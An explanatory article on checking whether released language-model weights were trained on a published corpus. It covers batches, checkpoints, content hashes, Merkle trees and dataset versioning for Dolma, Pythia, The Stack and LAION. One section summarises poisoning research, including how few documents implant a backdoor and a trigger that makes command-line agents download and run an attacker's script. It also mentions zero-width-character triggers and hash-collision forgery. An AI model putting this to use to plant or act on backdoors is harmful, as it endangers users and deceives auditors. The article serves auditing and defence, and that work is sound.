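# Verifying that released model weights came from a published training dataset

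## The claim that a model was trained on a published dataset

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which may run to many billions. Developers who release a model publish these weights as files. Some also publish the corpus, the collection of documents they say they used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Researchers search these corpora for the origin of a model's errors and biases, for leaked test questions, and for material that somebody planted. This work assumes that the model was trained on the published corpus. The weights contain no readable record of their origin, so anyone relying on that assumption has to verify it by other means.

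### From documents to weights

Pretraining software first cuts each document into tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. It then joins the documents end to end and slices the result into sequences of equal length. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check the run. The software for that run put a separator token after each document and cut the stream every 4,097 tokens. The model receives the first 4,096 tokens of each sequence and predicts the next token at every position, so the last token serves only as an answer. A sequence may hold several short documents or a fragment of a long one.

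A batch is the group of sequences used for one update of the weights. The software measures how badly the current weights predict the tokens in the batch, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and shifts all the weights a little before moving to the next batch. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used batches of 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 786,000 tokens per batch, so one pass through its 100-billion-token corpus took roughly 127,000 updates. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so training on the same batches in a different order leads to different final weights.

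During training, developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that they can resume after a hardware failure. Gensyn published one checkpoint for every 100 updates.

### The claim and its three links

The claim to be checked is that weights *W* came from corpus *D*, in order *P*, with code and settings *M*, and from nothing else. *D* and *P* together fix the sequence of batches *B*₁, *B*₂, …, *B*ₜ, where *T* is the number of updates. *M* fixes the starting weights *W*₀, normally through a random seed, and the rule *U* for each update:

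*W*ₜ = *U*(*W*ₜ₋₁, *B*ₜ; *M*), for *t* = 1, 2, …, *T*

The released weights *W* should be the result of the last update. "Nothing else" means that training used no extra batches and didn't start from another model's finished weights, and that nobody edited the weights afterwards.

The notation follows *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), which also formally defines a proof of training data. In that paper, *M* includes the model's design, the optimiser (the exact update rule), the random seeds and, where possible, details of the hardware. The hardware matters because different chips round the same sums differently, and on ordinary equipment an honest repetition of a run ends close to *W* without matching it exactly. A training transcript is a developer's full account of a run, with its data, data order, code, settings and checkpoints.

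The claim breaks into three links:

- **The identity of the corpus.** The files that an outsider downloads today have to be the files that the developer used. Cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the bytes, can settle this if the developer recorded them at the time.
- **The path from corpus to batches.** One corpus can yield countless training runs. A developer may filter it again, repeat one source four times, or stop halfway through, and the published files will look the same in every case.
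- **The path from batches to weights.** Given the right batches in the right order, the arithmetic has to lead to the released numbers and not to some others.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A developer could publish an exact copy of the corpus and an accurate record of the order, but upload the weights from a different run.

### How the claim can be false

The most innocent reason for a false claim is a clerical mistake. Laboratories train many versions of a model on many versions of a corpus, and files get mixed up. For example, the research group EleutherAI released one model in its Pythia family under the wrong label. Because nobody is trying to hide the mistake, even a fairly crude test may expose it.

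Data can also change after release. A claim that was true when the developer made it may no longer match the published dataset, because a host has removed documents or because the dataset is a list of web addresses whose pages have changed. The developer may have done nothing wrong and may not know about the change. An outsider who finds a mismatch between the weights and the dataset cannot easily tell this case from a lie.

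A lie about the training data is hard to detect because the developer can prepare for the test. Choi and colleagues assume a developer who trained on one dataset and declares another, but only when detection seems unlikely. This developer may fabricate checkpoints or search for a false account of the training that passes every known check.

The declared and actual training data can differ in two ways. Data addition is training on undeclared data. For example, a developer might publish a corpus of one million encyclopedia articles but train on those plus 250 pages that praise a particular company. Data subtraction is declaring data that the developer did not train on. If the published million includes 50,000 medical articles that were never used in training, users will overestimate the model's grounding in medicine. Replacing some documents with others combines addition and subtraction.

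Subtraction and addition require different tests. To look for subtraction, a tester can check whether the model shows signs of having trained on each declared document. Undeclared documents appear on no list, so unless the tester can guess what they were, the only trace of an addition is something in the weights that the declared data cannot account for. The motives also differ. Choi and colleagues mention texts on writing cyber-exploits as data that an auditor would want to know about, which a developer might leave off the list, and safety-enhancing data, which a developer might be tempted to list without using.

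### What outsiders have to work with

Donaghy and colleagues sort models by how much their developers release. Closed models, such as Claude Opus and Gemini, give users no weights at all. Open-weight models, among them Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, come with weights and only a partial account of the data. For open-source models such as OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, developers add the data and the training recipe. Gensyn proposes a further tier, "fully auditable", for its own Open-1B, where an outsider can repeat any update and compare the result bit for bit. For checking the claim, it helps to separate checkpoints from the rest:

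| What the outsider has | What the outsider can try |
|---|---|
| Weights only | Guess at the training data from the model's behaviour |
| Weights and corpus | Search the corpus, and test whether the model treats its documents as familiar |
| Weights, corpus, data order and checkpoints | Compare the weights before and after each stretch of training with the data declared for that stretch |
| Everything needed to replay the run | Repeat chosen updates and compare the outcome with the published one |

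Choi and colleagues have in mind an auditor who sees the data and checkpoints in confidence, which could also cover developers who will never publish a corpus.

Most open-weight releases stop at the first row. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the pretraining documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families, with a search that ended on 29 August 2026. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the corpus, but only one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets and none met the criterion for data replicability. All 14 open-source releases met the replicability criterion and also provided training code. Islam and Zaman selected the releases and sorted them into the two groups partly by whether the data were available, so 14 out of 41 is not an estimate of how common open data are. Disclosure also does not reliably improve with time. The report on Meta's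 first Llama model named its data sources and the proportion drawn from each, but the later Llama reports in the study have no equivalent breakdown.

Models can also be counted by use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models with disclosed and available training data drew 79.3% of downloads in the period up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025 (data to August). These figures also include image and audio models and small text classifiers, so for large language models they are better evidence of the trend than of the exact share.

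The label "open data" may not mean that the full training dataset was published. The European Open Source AI Index is a public database that scores base-model data separately from base-model weights. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide to the index, distinguishes a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset, and explains that the index accepts any one of them as disclosure. An outsider can compare bytes only if the full dataset is available. The guide also notes that developers often publish the data for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that shapes a model into an assistant, while keeping the pretraining data private.

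### How small a discrepancy can matter

An approximate check may not be enough, because a few hundred stray documents among hundreds of millions can affect a model's behaviour. The best evidence for this comes from research on backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned documents to the training data.

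Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in total. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to create a denial-of-service backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

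The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. They would not show up in a corpus size rounded to the nearest billion tokens.

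Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later stages of training. Hu and colleagues poisoned models that operate a computer's command line so that a trigger would make them download and run an attacker's script, then trained each model further on clean data before testing it. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about 100 million tokens, their 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the same size of model gave the command on 1.4% of prompts, and 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes they trained. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple backdoor measured straight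 after pretraining. The harder one took much more poison, though still too small a share of the corpus to show up in summary statistics.

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in models that call software tools, examined fine-tuning and reached the same conclusion as Souly and colleagues. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset determined whether the backdoor took hold, and a larger clean dataset offered no protection.

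Someone other than the developer can poison a training dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) estimates how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training corpus. About 3.4% of sampled web pages had comments. Of the comments inserted in a simulation, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so an attempt would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. At that rate, an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. The developer's claim would still be true if the attack succeeded, because the poisoned documents would be in the published corpus, where anyone could search for them. They would be missing from it if the developer had secretly added them to the training data.

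Missing or extra clean data can matter too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction and in response to requests with other names or none, the new model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The contrast with the harmless lists led the model to tie the behaviour to the name. An auditor who examined only the 5,000 lists would have seen no effect. All the language-model experiments used fine-tuning, so the size of any such effect in pretraining is unknown.

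## Content hashes for a corpus of many millions of documents

An outsider cannot directly compare a downloaded corpus with the copy on the developer's machines, but can compare their cryptographic hashes. The usual choice is SHA-256, a US government standard that turns a string of bytes of any length into a 256-bit (32-byte) fingerprint, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes give the same hash on every computer, and changing one comma in a terabyte of text gives a completely different hash.

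### What a matching hash proves

There are more possible files than possible hashes, so different files with the same hash must exist. Verification relies on nobody being able to find them. Someone who wants to alter a published document must match a hash that is already fixed, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts with SHA-256. A dishonest developer can instead write a harmless document and a poisoned one, vary both until their hashes match, then publish the harmless one and train on the other. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far beyond any computer.

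With a 128-bit hash, the developer's search shrinks to about 2⁶⁴ attempts, which a well-funded organisation can afford. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two files with the same SHA-1 hash after roughly 2⁶³ computations. SHA-1 is an older 160-bit function with a known weakness. Some fast hash functions offer no protection against deliberate forgery at any length. The documentation of xxHash, a popular one, describes it as non-cryptographic. Such functions are good enough for finding duplicate web pages, because two different pages will almost never share a 128-bit hash by accident.

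A matching hash is not evidence that the data are good or that anyone trained on them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for paying data owners, uses SHA-256 to bind a developer to a dataset and states that the hashes establish the integrity of the record but not the correctness of the training.

### Hashing files, documents or a tree

The simplest approach is to hash every file in the release and publish a manifest listing each file with its hash and size. Standard tools can check the files against it in one pass. But a file may hold many thousands of documents, and a changed file hash doesn't show which document changed. Anyone who repackages the corpus into different files also can no longer compare their copy with the manifest.

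Hashing every document separately solves both problems but takes more space. Donaghy and colleagues count 332.2 million documents in the training corpus for Gensyn's Open-1B. At 32 bytes each, the documents' SHA-256 hashes would fill about 10.6 gigabytes. That is a modest addition to the corpus, whose 450 billion tokens take up around 1.8 terabytes at a typical four bytes per token. But it is still too much to print in a paper, or for an outsider to download just to check one document.

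A Merkle tree condenses the whole list into a single hash. The developer hashes each document, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. As a toy example with two-digit hashes, suppose eight documents have the hashes in the first row below, and the developer hashes each pair *a* and *b* by taking the last two digits of 3*a* + 7*b*.

| Level | Hashes |
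|---|---|
| Documents 1 to 8 | 12, 57, 83, 40, 26, 91, 68, 05 |
| Pairs | 35, 29, 15, 39 |
| Groups of four | 08, 18 |
| Root | 50 |

The first pair, for example, gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 57 = 435, so its hash is 35. The developer publishes only the root, 50.

Now suppose that an outsider has a copy of document 3 and wants to know whether it belongs to the corpus. Whoever holds the tree sends three sibling hashes: 40 for document 4, 35 for the pair of documents 1 and 2, and 18 for documents 5 to 8. The outsider hashes document 3 and gets 83, then works upwards:

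- 83 joined with 40 gives 29.
- 35 joined with 29 gives 08.
- 08 joined with 18 gives 50, which matches the root.

If the outsider's copy differed and hashed to 84, the same steps would give 32, 29 and finally 13, and the check would fail. The toy hash is easy to cheat because about one altered document in a hundred would also hash to 83. A real tree uses SHA-256 at every step and hashes the two 32-byte values placed end to end.

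Each extra level doubles the number of documents a tree can hold but adds only one hash to a proof. Open-1B's largest source, a web corpus called DCLM-Baseline, contributes 240.0 million documents. A tree with 28 levels of joins can hold 268 million, so a proof for one document needs 28 sibling hashes, or 896 bytes. With all 332.2 million documents in the tree, a proof would need 29. A full list of hashes for the 9.97 billion documents in Dolma 3's source pool would take about 319 gigabytes, but a proof for one of them would need only 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

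The compact proof is most useful when the outsider holds only a few documents or when the corpus is confidential. Anyone with all the documents can instead rebuild the tree and compare roots. For confidential data, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* adds a random value, called a nonce, before hashing. Otherwise an outsider who guessed the exact text of a document could confirm the guess by hashing it.

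An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a document is in the corpus but not that one is missing. To prove absence, the developer has to sort the documents by hash. Two adjacent entries then prove that no document in the corpus has a hash between theirs. Sorting discards the original order, but a separate tree can preserve it. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking the work of a training provider, hashes each item together with its position, so two identical documents have different entries.

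How precisely a mismatch can be located depends on what is hashed at the bottom of the tree. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) ties each bottom-level hash to a column name and row number. If someone flips one label in a table of 100,000 rows, comparing the trees identifies the affected cell rather than a position in a file. For model files, the paper uses one hash for each named block of weights.

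### When the same text has different hashes

A hash covers bytes, and one text can correspond to many different strings of bytes.

| Difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Compression | The same file compressed at two settings |
| File splits | A thousand documents in one file, or spread over ten |
| Unicode form | "é" as one character (bytes C3 A9), or as "e" plus a combining accent (65 CC 81) |
| Line endings | A line break as one byte on Linux (0A), or two on Windows (0D 0A) |
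| Field order | A record with the text before the web address, or after it |

Hashing each document after decompression removes the effects of compression and file splits. Removing the remaining differences requires a canonical form, which is a fixed rule for writing a document as bytes before hashing it. The rule might be to take only the text field, encode it in UTF-8 (the standard way of storing Unicode characters) and use one kind of line ending.

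*RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, identifies each document by the first 128 bits of the SHA-256 hash of its UTF-8 text, with no further normalisation. Deduplicating by these identifiers reduced 785.8 million extracted documents to 111 million distinct texts. An outsider would have to run the same version of the text-extraction software with the same settings to get the same identifiers from the original web pages, and *RefinedGAW* specifies both.

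*CORTEX* (2026), a method for organising web-scale corpora, normalises text heavily before computing a 128-bit xxHash. It merges alternative Unicode forms, collapses spaces and line breaks, and deletes control characters and invisible zero-width characters. This catches more duplicates, but it erases differences that matter when checking training data. Under its Unicode rule, "x²" and "x2" become the same text. Collapsing spaces destroys the indentation that Python programs depend on. An attacker could also build a backdoor trigger out of zero-width characters, and the poisoned document would have the same hash as the clean one.

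A canonical form for verification should therefore preserve every difference that changes the output of the tokeniser, the software that turns text into numbers. The safest rule standardises the container (compression, file layout and field order) and leaves the text unchanged. The developer also has to publish the rule, because nobody can check a hash without reproducing the bytes that went into it.

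### Raw text or token files

Developers can hash the corpus as readable text, as the files of token numbers that they feed to the model, or as both. Hashes of the text are more widely useful because anyone can search the documents, and another developer with a different tokeniser can check for the same source material. However, the text can go through many processing steps before it reaches the model.

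Two developers could download identical files, confirm that every hash matches, and still train on different text. *SwaFlow* (2026) trained its models on Dolma 3 Mix, the training mixture that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published for its Olmo 3 models. The web portion of the mixture marks certain stretches of text for removal as duplicates but includes no instructions for removing them. *SwaFlow* left them in, so its training data differ from those of the related OLMo models. The marked stretches affect 14.3% of the documents but only 1.63% of the text by bytes.

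Hashing the token files would expose this difference, since they hold the data after cleaning and conversion. EleutherAI has released such files for its Pythia models as *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, a tokenised and shuffled version of its Pile corpus in 20 files of 30 gigabytes and one small remainder. At two bytes per token, that is about 300 billion tokens. An outsider who matches the hashes of those files has checked data much closer to what the model received.

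However, token hashes depend on the tokeniser and on details such as how many bytes store each number. *SwaFlow* used the tokeniser of another model, SmolLM2, so its token files would not have matched Ai2's even with identical text. Anyone who wants to search token files for a suspicious sentence must also convert them to text first. If a developer publishes hashes for the text, the tokeniser and the token files, an outsider can tokenise a sample of documents and confirm that the readable corpus produces the training files.

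### Tools that identify data by its hash

Several widely used tools already name data by a hash of its content, an approach known as content-addressed storage. These hashes differ in what they cover and how well they resist a determined forger.

| Tool | What it hashes | Usual hash function |
|---|---|---|
| Git | Files, directories and saved versions | SHA-1 |
| Git LFS | Whole large files | SHA-256 |
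| Xet | Chunks of about 64 kilobytes, combined into a file hash | BLAKE3 |
| DVC | Files and directories | MD5 |
| Software Heritage | Files, directories and saved versions of source code | SHA-1 |

Git, the standard system for tracking versions of software, works much like a Merkle tree. It hashes each file, then each directory as a list of names and hashes, and then each saved version, or commit. A single commit hash therefore identifies the exact contents of every file in the repository. Git handles very large files poorly, so an extension called Git LFS stores them elsewhere and puts a small pointer file in place of each. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer records the large file's SHA-256 hash and size. Anyone with the pointer can check a download using standard software.

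Hugging Face has been replacing Git LFS with its own system, Xet. *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reported that 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes had joined Xet within six months. Xet splits each file into chunks and stores each distinct chunk once. It sets chunk boundaries based on the content, so an insertion does not shift every later boundary. In an example from Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, adding the word "very" to a sentence changes three of eight chunks with fixed boundaries, but only one of four with content-based boundaries. When a data file changes, comparing chunk hashes can locate the change to within roughly 64 kilobytes.

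The rules for computing a Xet file hash are intricate. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft technical specification, describes a 64-bit running value that the software updates with every byte. A chunk ends when the top 16 bits of that value are all zero, if the chunk is between 8 and 128 kilobytes long. The software then joins the chunk hashes in groups of up to nine, and the hash values determine where most groups end. It uses one non-secret key for hashing chunks and another for hashing groups, which stops anyone from passing off a group of hashes as data. The result is unrelated to the file's SHA-256 hash, and the software rearranges its bytes when printing it. An outsider can more easily check the SHA-256 hash, which Xet pointers still include.

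DVC, a tool for tracking datasets alongside Git, stores an MD5 hash for each file. An ordinary laptop can produce two files with the same MD5 hash in seconds, so a DVC record can reveal an accidental mix-up but not a deliberate swap by a developer who prepared two matching files in advance. DVC versions before 3.0 also converted Windows line endings before hashing a text file, and later versions don't, so the same file can have two different DVC hashes.

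Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of public source code, computes its file identifiers in the same way as Git. The main release of The Stack v2, a large collection of code for training models, contains these identifiers and descriptive fields instead of the code, and users fetch each file from the archive. Because the identifier is computed from the file's content, users can hash the file they receive to detect a substitution, which they couldn't do with only a web address. The identifiers use SHA-1, which is the weak point here too, although Git now rejects files made with the known method of attack. The identifier covers the file's original bytes, and the dataset lists the character encoding separately. A user who decodes the file with the wrong encoding will get different text even though the hash is correct.

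### What the main corpora publish

Hashes from a corpus's makers and hashes from its hosting platform support different conclusions. Hugging Face automatically records a SHA-256 hash of each large file a developer uploads. If a download matches that hash, it is the file that someone uploaded. The match doesn't show that the developer trained on that file, and if an intruder replaced the file, Hugging Face would record a correct hash for the replacement. A hash that the makers computed from their training copy and published elsewhere would reveal both problems, especially if they signed it.

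| Corpus | Hashes from its makers | Hashes from the hosting platform |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | A 128-bit hash of each web document's text | SHA-256 of each data file |
| Dolma, first release | None for the documents | Only for a list of web addresses |
| FineWeb | None | SHA-256 of each data file |
| DCLM-Baseline | SHA-1 of the original web pages, copied from Common Crawl | SHA-256 of each data file |
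| The Stack v2 | A SHA-1 identifier for each source file, from Software Heritage | SHA-256 of the files that list the identifiers |
| Common Crawl | SHA-1 of each captured page | No SHA-256 manifest of whole files |

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages, is the raw source for most of the other corpora. It records a hash of each page as its crawler received it. DCLM-Baseline includes those hashes with its documents, but they cover the original web page with all its formatting code, so an outsider can't recompute them from the extracted text in the dataset. FineWeb, Hugging Face's web corpus, gives each document the random identifier that Common Crawl assigned to the capture, along with the web address and the archive file it came from. These help trace a document to its source, but the identifier would stay the same if somebody rewrote the text.

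Dolma 3 comes closest to a usable set of document hashes. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 describes giving each document a 128-bit hash of its text to find duplicates. The description of that step does not name the hash function, so an outsider would have to work out both the function and the exact form of the text before recomputing the hashes. Even then, 128 bits would be too few to rule out a forgery prepared in advance. In *tdf olmo3 common crawl*, an outside user lists stronger SHA-256 hashes beside what appear to be Dolma's own, for a small sample of documents collected in May 2026. Those hashes record the text as it stood then, months after Ai2 had trained the models.

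The first version of Dolma offered less. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists an identifier, the text, the source and two dates for each of its 3.4 billion documents, but no field for a content hash. Ai2's *dolma* repository on Hugging Face is only 1.39 megabytes. It holds lists of web addresses and a loading script, while the corpus itself sits on another server, so verifying every file in the repository would not check any of the training documents. Ai2's instructions for downloading the corpus from those addresses include no step for checking the files.

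An outsider also has to hash the right release. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* contains candidate documents before quality-based repetition and mixing, and its opening note directs readers to a separate repository for the actual training data. The pool repository holds documents from only two of the six sources, web pages and scientific PDFs. For the code, mathematics, arXiv papers and encyclopedia articles, it links to other datasets, three of them run by other organisations. A manifest of the pool repository would therefore omit four of the sources and describe a different collection from the one Ai2 used to train Olmo 3.

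## Versions, removals and copies of released corpora

Developers usually identify their training data by name. A model card, the page that describes a released model, might list "Dolma" or "the Pile". Several collections can share one name, and the owner can change a collection's contents at any time without renaming it.

### Dolma and the OLMo models

Ai2 lists six versions of Dolma in one repository, released between August 2023 and April 2024. In its datasheet for the corpus, Ai2 states only that it trained the OLMo family "on this dataset". According to the version list, it trained OLMo-1B on all of version 1.5, about 3 trillion tokens, and OLMo-7B on a sample of roughly 1.9 trillion tokens.

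In version 1.6, Ai2 removed a modest number of very short and repetitive documents. For version 1.7, it added sources such as RefinedWeb and StackExchange, tightened its quality filters and removed near-duplicates. The number of documents fell from 4.37 billion to 2.53 billion.

Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* names Dolma 1.7 as the training data, but the version number doesn't establish exactly which text the model was trained on. Ai2 used half of the Common Crawl text and half of C4, an older web corpus, went through Wikipedia twice, and used everything else once. It reports a total of 1,715 billion tokens, drawn from 2,308.5 billion, but the listed proportions add up to about 1,645 billion. Counting C4 in full would close nearly all of the gap, so one of the entries is probably wrong, though the table alone doesn't show which. The model then had a second training stage. VentureBeat's *AI2's open source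 OLMo model gets a more diversified dataset, two-stage curriculum* reports that this stage used another 50 billion tokens from a curated subset that left out Dolma's Common Crawl pages.

Ai2 gave its next mixtures new names. The mixture in *OLMoE* (2024) combined DCLM-Baseline with parts of Dolma 1.7. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists one dataset for pretraining and another for the later "midtraining" stage. Ai2 returned to the Dolma name with Olmo 3.

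| Model | Main pretraining data |
|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Dolma 1.5 |
| OLMo-7B | Sample of Dolma 1.5 |
| OLMo-7B-v1.7 | Sampled from Dolma 1.7 |
| OLMoE | OLMoE-Mix |
| OLMo 2 | olmo-mix-1124 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Olmo 3 32B | Dolma 3 Mix, 5.5 trillion tokens |

### The pool and the training mix

The token counts in *Olmo 3* show that the mix Ai2 drew from the Dolma 3 pool for training differs greatly in composition from the pool itself.

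| Source | Pool | Mix | Mix ÷ pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Encyclopedias | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

A ratio above one means that Ai2 repeated documents. For web pages, Ai2 sorted the pool into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then sampled more heavily from the better groups. An outsider therefore needs a manifest that lists each document as many times as it appears in the mix.

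The published mixes are reconstructions of the data that Ai2 sampled during training. According to a footnote in *Olmo 3*, they include all the tokens that the model trained on. A hash of the published files can prove that two people have the same reconstruction, but outsiders still have to trust that Ai2 reconstructed the data correctly.

The two model sizes also need separate datasets. Ai2 planned one pass through 5.93 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model but stopped at 5.5 trillion, so Ai2's *Olmo-3-1125-32B* points to a dataset called dolma3_mix-5.5T-1125. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* calls the smaller model's dataset "dolma3_6T-mix-1025", but the repository that Ai2 links to elsewhere is named dolma3_mix-6T-1025. A reader will guess that these are the same dataset, but a script that searches for the model card's name won't find the repository.

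### Citing a fixed version

Citing a Git commit identifies data more precisely than citing a name. A branch, such as the default one usually called "main", is a label for the latest commit in a line of work, so it moves whenever somebody adds a commit. A tag normally stays on one commit, but the owner can delete it and reuse the name, so only the commit hash always refers to the same contents.

Dolma's main branch changed in April 2024, when Ai2 merged *v1_7 update*, a proposal by staff member kylel with 2,457 added lines, as commit 37f853d. Version 1.7 is now the default, so a script that loads "allenai/dolma" without naming a version gets the 2024 data, even if its author wrote it for an earlier release.

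To avoid this, users can pin a revision, which means telling the download software exactly which version to fetch. Hugging Face's software accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. Ai2's example for loading an Olmo 3 checkpoint uses "stage1-step10000", which is a branch name, so Ai2 could later change the weights it points to. A careful citation gives the full 40-digit commit hash, because another commit could start with the same seven digits shown on web pages.

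Pinning Dolma's repository keeps the download lists and the loading script unchanged, but not the text, which is stored elsewhere. Software can also stop working with pinned data. Oumi, which makes tools for training models, warns that Dolma's script needs a version of Hugging Face's datasets library older than 4.0.0.

### The replaced Pythia models

*Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes EleutherAI's Pythia as one of the most widely used model suites of its kind. EleutherAI trained each of the original sizes twice, once on the standard Pile and once on a deduplicated copy. In 2023 it added models with 14 million and 31 million parameters. The Pythia changelog, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, mentioned plans to train deduplicated versions of these two models later, which implied that the existing ones had used the standard Pile.

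Notes on EleutherAI's *pythia-14m* and *pythia-31m* confirm that, until 27 February 2026, those addresses held models EleutherAI had trained on the deduplicated Pile. They now hold models trained on the standard Pile. The older 14-million-parameter model has moved to *Pythia-14M-deduped*, where the card still describes it as having no "separate non-deduplicated variant", which has been untrue since the replacement.

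The weights under the name "pythia-14m" have been replaced, so downloading them by name today gives different weights than it did in 2025, with no error message. Before the replacement, the main branch of EleutherAI's repository was at commit f330256. A request for that commit either returns the old weights or fails.

The mix-up affected PolyPythias, a published study that compared training runs with different random seeds. According to an independent note on the suite, *Pythia*, seed 0 was the deduplicated model for the two smallest sizes, while seeds 1 to 9 were standard-Pile models. Some differences the study attributed to random variation could therefore come from the data. The error is traceable because the evaluation files for seed 0 recorded the model's commit hash as well as its name.

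Local copies keep old contents under the old name. UMass Unity's *Pythia* lists a copy of "pythia-14m", downloaded on 2 April 2025, for users of a university computing cluster. The date implies that this copy is the deduplicated model, but only a hash of the file could confirm it.

### What outsiders can check after a removal

Owners also change corpora for legal and ethical reasons. Ai2, for instance, has a form for people who want their personal data removed from Dolma. Even a justified removal can make an accurate claim about training data harder to verify.

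The Pile, published by EleutherAI at the end of 2020, included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright. In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, persuaded the site that hosted Books3 to take it down. Other people then published altered copies of the Pile, including pile-uncopyrighted, which omits Books3 and several other parts. The model card for *Readout recipe-control models (31M, 4 matched arms)* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as a slice of the Pile but names two sources that don't contain the same text, pile-uncopyrighted and EleutherAI's token files for Pythia.

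An outsider with the reduced copy can still check the documents that remain, but can't rebuild Pythia's batches. Books3 made up about 12% of the Pile, so an average Pythia batch of 1,024 sequences would have included around 120 sequences from it. EleutherAI's token files allow a fuller check because they contain the stream of tokens Pythia trained on, including the books. Converting the tokens back into text would reproduce the books, so using the files carries some of the same legal risk as using Books3.

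BigCode lets programmers opt out of The Stack, its collection of source code, and leaves their repositories out of later versions. It trained its StarCoder2 models on version 2.0.1 of The Stack v2, and version 2.1.0 dropped more repositories. An outsider with only the newer version has an incomplete list of the training data. Someone with the older version still has an identifier for every removed file, and can use it to check a copy from the Software Heritage archive or from the programmer. However, BigCode asks users in its terms to replace old copies with the latest usable version, which respects the opt-outs but leaves outsiders who comply without the list needed to check StarCoder2.

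**LAION-5B** consisted of links to more than 5 billion captioned images. The nonprofit LAION withdrew it in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material and had about 1,000 cases confirmed. In August 2024 LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 suspect links removed. It also removed a much larger number of harmless links so that nobody could find the illegal images by comparing the two versions.

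An outsider can check a download of Re-LAION-5B against its file hashes, and anyone who kept the original LAION-5B list can confirm which entries were kept. Neither check shows what the removed links pointed to, and in most countries private researchers cannot legally view that material. Image generators from before LAION-5B was withdrawn, such as the first versions of Stable Diffusion, used subsets of it. Re-LAION-5B is a close substitute for their training list, but they did not train on it.

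### A manifest that survives deletion

A developer can delete a document and still keep evidence that it was once in the corpus. This requires a manifest of the full corpus from before the first deletion. The developer should sign the manifest digitally, using a private key to produce a code that anyone can check with the matching public key. Outsiders should keep copies of the manifest so that the developer can't quietly replace it.

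When a developer has to remove a document, they delete the text but leave its hash in the manifest. If the manifest is a Merkle tree, the root stays the same, and outsiders can check the remaining documents as before.

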